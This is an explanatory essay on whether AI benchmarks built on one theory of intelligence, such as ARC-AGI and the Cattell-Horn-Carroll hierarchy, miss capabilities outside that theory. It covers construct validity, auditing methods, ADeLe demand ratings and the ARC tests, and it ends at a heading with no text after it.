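# Do benchmarks built on one theory of intelligence miss capabilities outside it?

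## What it means for a test of intelligence to miss a capability

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems, and safety researchers use them to judge what a system could do if misused. Most benchmarks cover a subject or a skill, such as chemistry or programming. For theory-built benchmarks, designers derive the tasks, test conditions and scoring from a stated account of what intelligence is. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is based on the idea that intelligence means learning new tasks efficiently. Other scores use the list of abilities that psychologists have extracted from human test results.

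A system might have abilities that a benchmark's theory of intelligence gives no reason to look for. Its score could then be too low, or it could be accurate for the abilities in the theory but give no information about the others. Either outcome matters most when somebody is reassured by a low score.

The temptation to do so is easy to understand. A pupil who fails an algebra test usually cannot do algebra, and readers carry the habit over to machines. But a score never yields that conclusion alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic of any such conclusion as

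M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference. Their example of low scores comes from sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict the life outcomes of young people, the models all did badly, and some researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Before anyone concludes that, they have to rule out duller explanations, such as too few cases or missing variables. For an AI system, the step from "it scored 10%" to "it cannot do this" needs assumptions of its own: that the test called for the ability, that the scoring counted it, and that the conditions let the system use it.

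Readers also generalize a result from one system to all of them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about a specific model, and the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time.

### Capability, construct and validity

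A capability is something a system can do under some realistic set of instructions, tools and effort, whether or not a test has shown it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin defend a similar definition, in which a model has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. They identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it, including the procedure for choosing each output and any added prompts, as background conditions. On that account, a model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under another.

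A construct is the unobserved quality that a test's designers want to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Fluid reasoning, roughly the power to solve unfamiliar problems, is a construct. Finding the fault in a particular program is a capability, which fluid reasoning might partly explain.

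Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct, the trait or ability the test is meant to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores rather than of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another. One problem he named is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a pupil may score higher on a reading test because they already know the passage, and a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading gives poor readers scores that Messick calls "invalidly low".

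Whether a test misses a capability depends on what its score is claimed to measure. Suppose a good test of fluid reasoning gives a low score to a system with vast recall and little else. The score is valid as a measure of fluid reasoning, but it becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of intelligence or of what the system can do. A defender of the benchmark can always fairly reply that the missing ability was never part of the construct, but must then give up the claim that the score measures anything broader.

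People can disagree about what a construct includes. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct that American teachers called "mathematical power".

### How a benchmark misses an ability

A blind spot is a capability that a benchmark cannot register. It can arise in three places:

- **The items.** No item calls for the ability. Grid puzzles, for instance, cannot reveal whether a system can talk a stranger into making a payment.
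- **The scoring.** An item calls for the ability, but the scoring caps it or averages it away, as when excellent chemistry disappears into an average that law questions dominate.
- **The conditions.** The test situation hides the ability. A system may work out the right answer and lose the mark because the reply is not in the required format.

Gaps in a test's items are the hardest to notice because they leave no wrong answers to inspect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this problem as "domain undersampling", where the items cover only a narrow, typical slice of the construct. Adding more items from the same slice makes the score more precise but doesn't widen what the test covers.

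*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) reports that MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On those two subjects alone, with four options per question, a system that knew all the chemistry and guessed at the law would average about 36%, while one that knew all the law and guessed at the chemistry would average 89%. A cap on scores can also hide capabilities. Once the strongest systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines as saturation. Anything a system can do beyond that level goes unrecorded. In Messick's terms, both problems are underrepresentation, introduced after the items have been answered.

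Most of the documented cases concern the conditions of the test. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term auxiliary factor for a feature of the test situation that can hide an ability without being part of it. They describe an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank. Language models often did worse when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the experimenters simply compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The question required the models to judge the grammar, which is a different task from knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a comparison in which people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt,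 the models did as well as the people or better.

A low score can reflect both a real lack of ability and a test's failure to reveal an ability the model has. In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study interpreted GPT-3.5's falling scores at two and three places back as a limit on working memory. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) ran open-source models on the task and attributed the poor results at least partly to models failing to understand the task or to keep following it. A real memory limit could also contribute.

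Experts also sometimes disagree about which skills are auxiliary. GPT-3 did well on letter puzzles of the form "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?" Lewis and Mitchell then reshuffled the alphabet, scores dropped, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. The low scores were correct if such counting is part of drawing analogies, but otherwise the test missed a capability. More data from the same puzzles would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what the ability to draw analogies includes.

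Millière and Rathkopf think researchers check for undeserved success far more often than for undeserved failure, and suspect that this comes from a reasonable fear of humanising machines. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists many reasons why benchmarks overstate ability, including test questions that leak into the training data. The same benchmark can both overstate and understate ability. On simplified ARC puzzles, Mitchell's group found that models sometimes reached correct answers by unintended rules, and sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to draw the grid because they misjudged its dimensions from an image.

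### The theories behind the tests

The oldest relevant theory is Charles Spearman's general factor. Early in the twentieth century, he noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single dimension to summarise the correlations. If AI systems show the same pattern, a fairly narrow test could predict a wide range of abilities, and leaving some of them untested would matter less.

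The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed below it, and narrower abilities below each of those. Psychologists built it from differences between people, so the data they used could not reveal an ability that no human has or that all humans have equally.

François Chollet, who created ARC, defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into competence at new tasks. By this definition, a system could have a great many skills and little intelligence, so a system with extensive capabilities can, by design, score low on ARC.

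Other designers work from a list of cognitive faculties, such as perception, attention, memory, planning and social understanding, and test each one. Their tests don't measure anything that isn't on the list.

There is some evidence that one test can stand in for many. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which concern capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Two capability benchmarks with different labels often ranked the models about as similarly as two with the same label. But the researchers left out any task that takes more than one exchange, which excludes most work with tools. A strong correlation across 53 models also doesn't rule out one model with an unusual profile, which is the case a safety evaluator worries about.

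### Theory-built benchmarks and task-based evaluation

Task-based evaluation does not rely on a theory of intelligence. The evaluator samples work that people want done or fear being done, such as repairing a fault in a real program or breaking into a test network, without claiming to measure intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar distinction in 1955. They noted that the behaviour in a work sample may be an end in itself, whereas testers use a construct when they have no definite criterion for the quality of interest and must measure it indirectly.

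Success on a work sample needs little interpretation, which is a large advantage, but it supports few predictions about other tasks. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which no test result exists, and that only a construct of some generality supports such forecasts. If the theory behind an AI benchmark is right, its scores can help predict performance on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. If the theory is wrong, those predictions fail on tasks that no one is testing. Task samples have blind spots too, but readers can inspect the list of tasks and see what is missing.

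### What benchmark designers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, is the best survey of how benchmark designers handle these problems. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445.

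The reviewers coded each article on 21 questions about the phenomenon under test, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the scoring checks for an exact match with the right answer. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

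| What the reviewers coded | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Selects items at least partly by a plan of the task space | 55.2% |
| Uses random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Takes items only from data that were ready to hand | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |

Most papers define what they measure, though about half of those definitions are contested. The reviewers did not record whether a paper justifies its sample of tasks, so the sampling rows are the nearest substitute. Even a planned sample is based on the designer's own definition, so the test will miss any ability outside that definition, however carefully the designer samples.

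Two less prominent counts bear more directly on blind spots. In 253 codings, the benchmark covered only part of the phenomenon as its authors defined it, while in 196 its authors claimed to cover all of it. In 422 codings, the benchmark used only the model's outputs, while in 32 it required access to the model itself, the kind of access Hu and Frank used to find hidden grammatical competence. The reviewers also judged that the authors' claims stayed within the scope of their definitions in 435 codings and went beyond it in 18. If that is right, much of the overreading probably happens after publication. The search did not include benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

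### What would show that a benchmark has missed something

A disagreement between two benchmarks does not by itself show that either one misses a capability. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models rank differently on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Those votes measure what people like, so the difference in rankings does not show which ability, if any, ARC-AGI missed. Cronbach and Meehl argued more generally that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct.

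Their account of concurrent validity suggests a better standard. The investigator gives the test and, at essentially the same time, obtains an independent measure on the same subjects. To show that a benchmark has a blind spot, an investigator would demonstrate the ability in the same model at the same time, without reusing the benchmark's items or scoring. The investigator would also record the model's harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The timing matters because developers update their models, and a success by next year's version does not show that this year's version had the ability.

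Recording the harness also helps explain why a benchmark missed an ability. If the system shows the ability under the benchmark's conditions, the problem is in the items or the scoring. If it shows the ability only with better tools or more computation, the conditions may have hidden it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that changing the harness, or putting more effort into elicitation (getting a system to show its best performance), can substantially change a model's results on the same benchmark. Its own figures come from one simple harness, and it presents them as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve.

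The demonstration also needs controls. Mitchell retells the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof and convinced an official inquiry in 1904. Three years later, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or kept his face out of sight. Hans could not count, but he could read tiny changes in a human face, an ability the arithmetic questions were not designed to detect.

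## Stating the theory and mapping the test items

An evaluator can find some of a benchmark's blind spots before running any model, using only its documentation and test items. The evaluator writes down the theory behind the benchmark, including the parts its designers left unstated, and then records which abilities each item requires. This shows which conclusions a low score could never support, and people agree on those limits more easily before anyone has a score to defend. It cannot show how well any system performs.

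### Where a theory enters a benchmark

The designers of a hypothetical planning benchmark define planning as finding the shortest sequence of moves to a goal. They write 200 puzzles about stacking blocks, ask for one written answer to each without tools, give a mark only for the shortest plan, and publish the average as a measure of planning ability. Their theory shapes the definition of the capability, the choice of items, the test conditions, the scoring and the interpretation of the result.

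The definition leaves out revising plans when something goes wrong, which another designer might consider the most important part. Intelligence as a whole can be defined in even more ways. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including success on IQ tests, maximising rewards, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. A designer who starts from efficient learning will tend to write unfamiliar puzzles, while one who starts from prediction will want questions about what happens next.

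The block puzzles narrow the definition further, because a system could schedule deliveries well and still lose track of blocks described in words. The ban on tools rules out a system that would write and run a short search program. The scoring gives zero both to a plan with one unnecessary move and to an incoherent answer.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault called amalgamation, in which designers make an item harder by combining many simple tasks. Suppose an item contains ten easy additions and earns a mark only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets 95% of additions right will pass about 60% of such items, if its errors are independent. The system looks much worse at arithmetic even though the individual additions are no harder.

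The last step goes from the average score to a claim about planning. It assumes that performance on the benchmark justifies inferring the broader capability, an assumption *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) calls transferability. Kalaitzidis worries that people read too much into high scores. The same assumption also misleads readers when they conclude from a low score that the system cannot plan.

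### The four-step audit

Kalaitzidis proposes an audit, which he names Epistematics, for finding such assumptions before anyone builds or runs a benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Specify the capability, as technical papers and public statements describe it.
2. Extract the theoretical assumptions that the claim invokes or implies.
3. Derive what those assumptions require of the system's architecture and its environment.
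4. Test whether the evaluation criteria can separate the capability from its proxies, meaning simpler behaviours that would earn the same score.

A benchmark fails the fourth step if a system without the target mechanism can pass the benchmark, or if the benchmark cannot distinguish a system that has the mechanism from those that lack it.

His worked example is *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do About It* (2026), a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They argue that current models learn almost nothing after deployment because human experts train them from outside. Their alternative has three parts: System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each. The capability they claim is autonomous learning, or adapting through interaction with the world without people managing the training.

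For the second step, Kalaitzidis looks at the traditions the proposal invokes. In cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and feedback, learning is the correction of errors in real time as the environment responds. In ecological psychology, an organism perceives by moving through a real environment, so nobody can fix its input in advance. Situated and sociocultural theories treat competence as something a person has in a setting, with tools and other people around.

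These accounts are demanding. The cybernetic one, for example, requires a system to change its behaviour through live feedback, so a model whose weights stay fixed after deployment does not qualify.

The proposal has two main tests of the whole system. One counts the trials the system needs to learn a new task and compares that number with people's. The other counts the hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Both measure how quickly performance improves, but not how the system learns. A system trained on similar tasks could match the human number of trials without correcting its errors as it works. Kalaitzidis therefore proposes that testers deliberately cut the feedback and see whether learning suffers.

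He names five ways in which benchmarks go wrong like this, and finds the first, third and fourth of them in the proposal:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Proxy substitution | The benchmark measures success at a task, which a system can reach by exploiting statistical regularities |
| Architectural indistinguishability | The score does not reveal whether the system's design even permits the mechanism |
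| Context blindness | The testers never vary the context, so general competence looks the same as skill at one family of tasks |
| Criterion leakage | A system that matches a human figure, such as learning speed, gets credit for the human process |
| Approximation ceiling | All the problems are as tidy as those the system was optimised for, so the test never reaches the point where it would break down |

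The second step leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. Researchers can cite cybernetics as an inspiration without accepting everything its founders required of learning. Kalaitzidis replies that a claim based on a tradition must keep whatever is essential to that tradition, and adds that the two tests fail even the narrower kind of learning included in the proposal. He expects independent auditors to derive comparable requirements and considers any disagreement informative. But he reports no second auditor, so we don't know how closely two auditors would agree. He also says that the audit produces candidate criteria, which experiments must validate.

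### Turning the audit toward missed abilities

In all five failure modes, a system gets credit it does not deserve. The table summarising Kalaitzidis's audit has a column for predicted false positives but none for false negatives. His fourth step mentions systems that have the mechanism and go unrecognised, but he does not develop the idea.

A strict auditor could even create blind spots, because Kalaitzidis wants proof of a particular mechanism, while a capability is anything a system can do, however it does it. A model that masters a new task by drawing on a huge number of training examples has still mastered it. If the task is breaking into a computer network, the break-in does harm whether or not the model has a feedback loop.

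To catch missed abilities, the auditor also needs to predict, in every row, which system would have the capability and still fail the test. For example, a system whose harness lets it keep notes between attempts would fail on the count of trials if the testers wiped the notes after each trial. Any model that reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes and then writes fluently in dozens of languages would fail on the hours of language. That failure would correctly show that the model learns inefficiently, but it would be misleading about the model's language ability.

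That question exposes faults in the conditions and the scoring. It is less useful for finding missing items, because the auditor is still working from the benchmark's own list of requirements. The auditor should also list capabilities from other sources, such as paid work, records of what earlier systems have done, or reports of misuse, and look for an item that would register each one. If there isn't one, the benchmark misses that capability, and changing the conditions or scoring won't fix it.

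### Rating what each item demands

Going through thousands of items by hand is slow, and two readers may describe the same item differently. Zhou and colleagues, a team that includes José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on the measurement of machine intelligence, built a method for doing it at scale. They call it ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. It rates each item on 18 scales according to what the item requires of whoever solves it:

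- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming and abstracting concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
- Five cover knowledge: everyday life, the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the formal sciences, and applied fields such as medicine and law.
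- Two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books or online, and volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A rubric describes every level and gives three example items for each. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

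GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on final levels. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale, with an average of 0.86. This good agreement shows that people and the model applied the rubrics similarly, but not that the rubrics describe how a machine solves the items.

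*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a demand by what a fully competent solver must have in order to answer correctly, but a model may answer correctly in some other way.

From the ratings, Zhou and colleagues work out an ability for each model on each scale. They keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one of interest, and plot the success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it has an even chance:

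P(success | demand = ability) = 0.5

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, averaged 62% on the 3,785 items left for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability score was 4.3. If a designer repeated the hardest items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. A low average can therefore come from a hard mix of items, and this method removes that source of error.

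The profiles also predict success on individual items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the 19 numbers for each item and compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. The table gives the chance that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

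| Predictor | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings (numerical summaries of the wording) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the ratings grows as the test moves away from familiar material, which suggests that they capture something general. But the predictions worsen most for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the fifteen models, the figure drops from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Prediction is weakest for the kind of system that safety evaluators most need to predict. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult items and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover.

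### What the ratings revealed about benchmarks

Many of the 20 benchmarks do not match their descriptions. One set of civil service exam questions is described as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its items also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale, so a system could reason well and still fail because it lacked knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish moderate ability from strong ability.

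In an essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compares the abilities that benchmark designers claimed to measure with those the ratings support. Of 14 benchmarks, nine score 0% for validity, and the best, a set of university science problems called SciBench, scores 40%. The percentages are consistent with dividing the number of abilities both claimed and measured by the number on either list. The standard is harsh enough that the LSAT, the American law school admission test, gets 0%, although nobody can pass it without reading and reasoning. A benchmark that scores zero may still measure something, because the score means only that no claimed ability met the team's criterion for being measured.

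Most of the 20 benchmarks place no demand on modelling other minds or on spatial reasoning, and their demands on verbal expression are generally low. Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 usable items on modelling other minds and advise caution with the results. A developer could run all 20 benchmarks and learn very little about a model's social abilities.

### A coverage table

An auditor can also use these ratings to make a table of the abilities that a set of benchmarks covers. The numbers below are invented to show the method. Each is the percentage of items that demand a given ability at level 3 or higher.

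| Benchmark | Reading | Logic | Quantities | Science knowledge | Modelling other minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science examination | 30 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Law admission test | 85 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics contest | 10 | 80 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Date puzzles | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is empty, so two systems that differed only in how well they work out what other people believe would get the same scores on all four benchmarks. Adding a second mathematics contest would not fill the column. The auditor has to add items that require the missing ability or drop any claim about it.

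A full column is not a guarantee either. In the science examination, many items must demand both logic and knowledge, and a wrong answer does not reveal which was lacking. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, borrow a way of writing this down from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 − s if the system has the skills the item requires, and g if it does not

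Here s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. The designer must also decide what "has the skills" means. An AND rule requires every skill on the list, so a system with superb logic and no chemistry fails the chemistry items, and its logic goes undetected. An OR rule requires only one skill, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the system used.

The remedy is to include items that demand one ability and little else. Current benchmarks contain few of these, so Zhou and colleagues settled for items on which no other demand is higher than the one being tested. This still admits items that make two equally high demands. The table also describes only the items, but the test conditions or scoring can hide an ability even when its column is full. Each entry therefore needs a note of the answer format, the tools allowed and the scoring rule.

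### Abilities without a scale

The table can reveal a gap in the test items only if it has a column for the missing capability. Suppose a model could recognise its own writing among texts by other models. None of the 18 scales describes this ability. A rater would assign an item testing it some level of reading and attention, and the table would look complete even though it had no column for the ability itself.

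The scales are a theory of what abilities there are. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from an earlier taxonomy based on human psychology, the study of animal minds and AI research, keeping what suited language models and leaving out abilities such as hearing. They acknowledge that the scales do not fully cover navigation, robotics or work with images. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the tests allow no external tools, that no scale covers acting as an agent, and that no item rates above level 5. The post concludes that estimates for the most capable models are therefore weaker.

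The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, provided that researchers go on to test how well the scales predict actual results. Such testing can identify a useless scale, because dropping it would not make the predictions worse. But it cannot reveal a missing scale, because the predictions are tested on the same kinds of benchmark that leave out the missing ability. Zhou and colleagues report that six of their dimensions predict success about as well as all 19. If removing thirteen dimensions makes so little difference, the absence of a twentieth that nobody thought of could also go unnoticed.

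The team makes a stronger case against the main alternative, which is to derive the scales from patterns in how models' scores differ. An ability that every current model has, or that every one lacks, produces no such differences, so this method misses it. Researchers who fix the scales in advance can include such an ability if they think of it.

### Does evaluation need a theory?

If every list of abilities is a theory, an evaluator might want either a better theory or none. Jo and Wilson want theories stated openly. By a theory of capability they mean an account of how an ability produces answers, and they argue that anyone who publishes an average already relies on one. The usual choice is classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus an error ε that averages out to zero:

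φ = θ + ε

That is often reasonable for people, but language models make systematic errors that depend on a question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context. If an awkward answer format lowers a model's score by 20 points on every item, its average will still be 20 points too low after ten thousand more items in that format.

To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories. The rankings were mostly similar, but the estimates of social reasoning differed. Under one theory, only weaker social reasoning could explain bad results on a film recommendation task. Another theory included knowledge of the world as a separate skill, which could explain those results instead, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.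 Without an independent test of social reasoning, nobody can tell whether the first theory underestimated it or the second overestimated it.

This supports their claim that unstated assumptions escape checking, but gives less support to the idea that stating them is enough. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether other theories give the same result. All four entries concern items already in the benchmark. Reanalysing answers to these items under other theories will not reveal an ability that no item requires, so the card needs a fifth entry for known capabilities that the benchmark leaves out.

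*On the Measure of a Model* takes the other side and proposes that evaluators drop the notion of intelligence altogether. It separates three assumptions: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that intelligence is a real property behind the performance (realism). Only generality, it argues, is necessary. A model's generality is its expected performance over the task environment:

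E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

where f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, and Q is a probability distribution that says how much each task counts.

The argument against realism has some force, since an evaluator can report what a system does without deciding whether one property explains it. But somebody still has to choose which tasks Q contains and how much each one counts, and that choice determines what is measured, as a theory of intelligence did before. A model that goes from complete failure to complete success on a dangerous task gains a tenth of a percentage point if the task has a weight of one in a thousand, and nothing if its weight is zero.

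The difficulty appears in the paper's own thought experiment, in which three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The engineer who believes in generality builds a robot that succeeds at all three, but only because polo was in that engineer's Q from the start, and neither engineer would have found out whether their robot could swim.

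A mathematical argument in the paper has the same problem. Its stated conclusion is that testing on n tasks with m items each reduces the error in estimating overall performance to the order of 1/√(nm), but the derivation gives a sum of two errors, of order 1/√m and 1/√n. Adding items to the same tasks does not reduce the second error. Even this weaker result assumes that the evaluator draws tasks at random from Q, which benchmark designers seldom do.

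The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jo and Wilson ask for a stated link between ability and answers, but that ability need not be intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* rejects intelligence but still needs a stated Q. An evaluator who follows either paper has to publish the list of tasks and their weights, and an auditor can compare that list with capabilities found elsewhere.

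## The ARC-AGI tests: intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI is a good case for this kind of comparison because its designers publish their theory, scoring rule and sample tasks, and other evaluators have tested the same models on practical work. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.5% on the newest ARC test, although it could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person hours. By November the best models were scoring close to 100%.

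### Chollet's definition

Chollet set out his theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, still quotes its central sentence, which defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. With some indices left out, his formula is

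I = Avg_{T ∈ scope} [ w_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ]

- **Scope** is the set of tasks T that the evaluator cares about, and w_T is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at task T.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p_C is its probability.
- **Priors (P)** are whatever the system contains before training that helps with the task, as a share of the full solution.
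- **Experience (E)** is the new and relevant information that the system takes in during training, on the same scale.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution that the training does not supply, so that the system has to work it out.

Chollet expresses these shares using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would perform the task. No general method can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate I for a real system, and the ARC tests only approximate it.

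Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose GD is 0.6. The first has P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, which gives a ratio of 2. The second has P = 0.3 and E = 0.9, which gives 0.5. By this definition, the first is four times as intelligent on this task. If the training already covers everything in the task, GD is zero and the system scores zero, however well it performs.

Chollet intended that result. He argues that developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that skill gained this way hides how well a system generalises. A language model learns contract law and Turkish from its training, so the formula gives it little credit for knowing either. Where that knowledge helps with a task, it adds to the denominator.

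The formula allows tasks that involve language, but the ARC tests exclude them because people and machines bring such different knowledge to them. Designers may assume that test-takers have only what psychologists call core knowledge: object persistence, elementary geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. ARC-AGI-3 environments contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and colors don't carry their conventional meanings, such as green for "go".

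*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it grants that efficient acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The difference matters here because a capability is also a capacity, and two systems with the same capabilities can get very different values of I.

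### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-1 appeared with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds per task. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

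Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while language models improved on most other benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third test, explains that these models could retrieve and blend patterns from their training but could not adapt to a new task. Scores rose once developers built models that reason at length before answering, and the Foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the change. This is a real success for the theory, but anyone who followed AI only through ARC-AGI-1 between 2019 and 2024 would have missed almost everything language models were learning to do.

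ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per task. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

Some of that progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. While the Foundation was checking Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The Foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in Gemini 3's training, and suspects that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that the models have much less need to adapt to new ones.

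The third version, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win, and has to work out both and then carry out a plan over a series of levels that build on one another.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public ones for demonstration, 55 are semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and the Foundation guards the other 55 more closely for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. A typical person may still fail several.

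### How moves become a score

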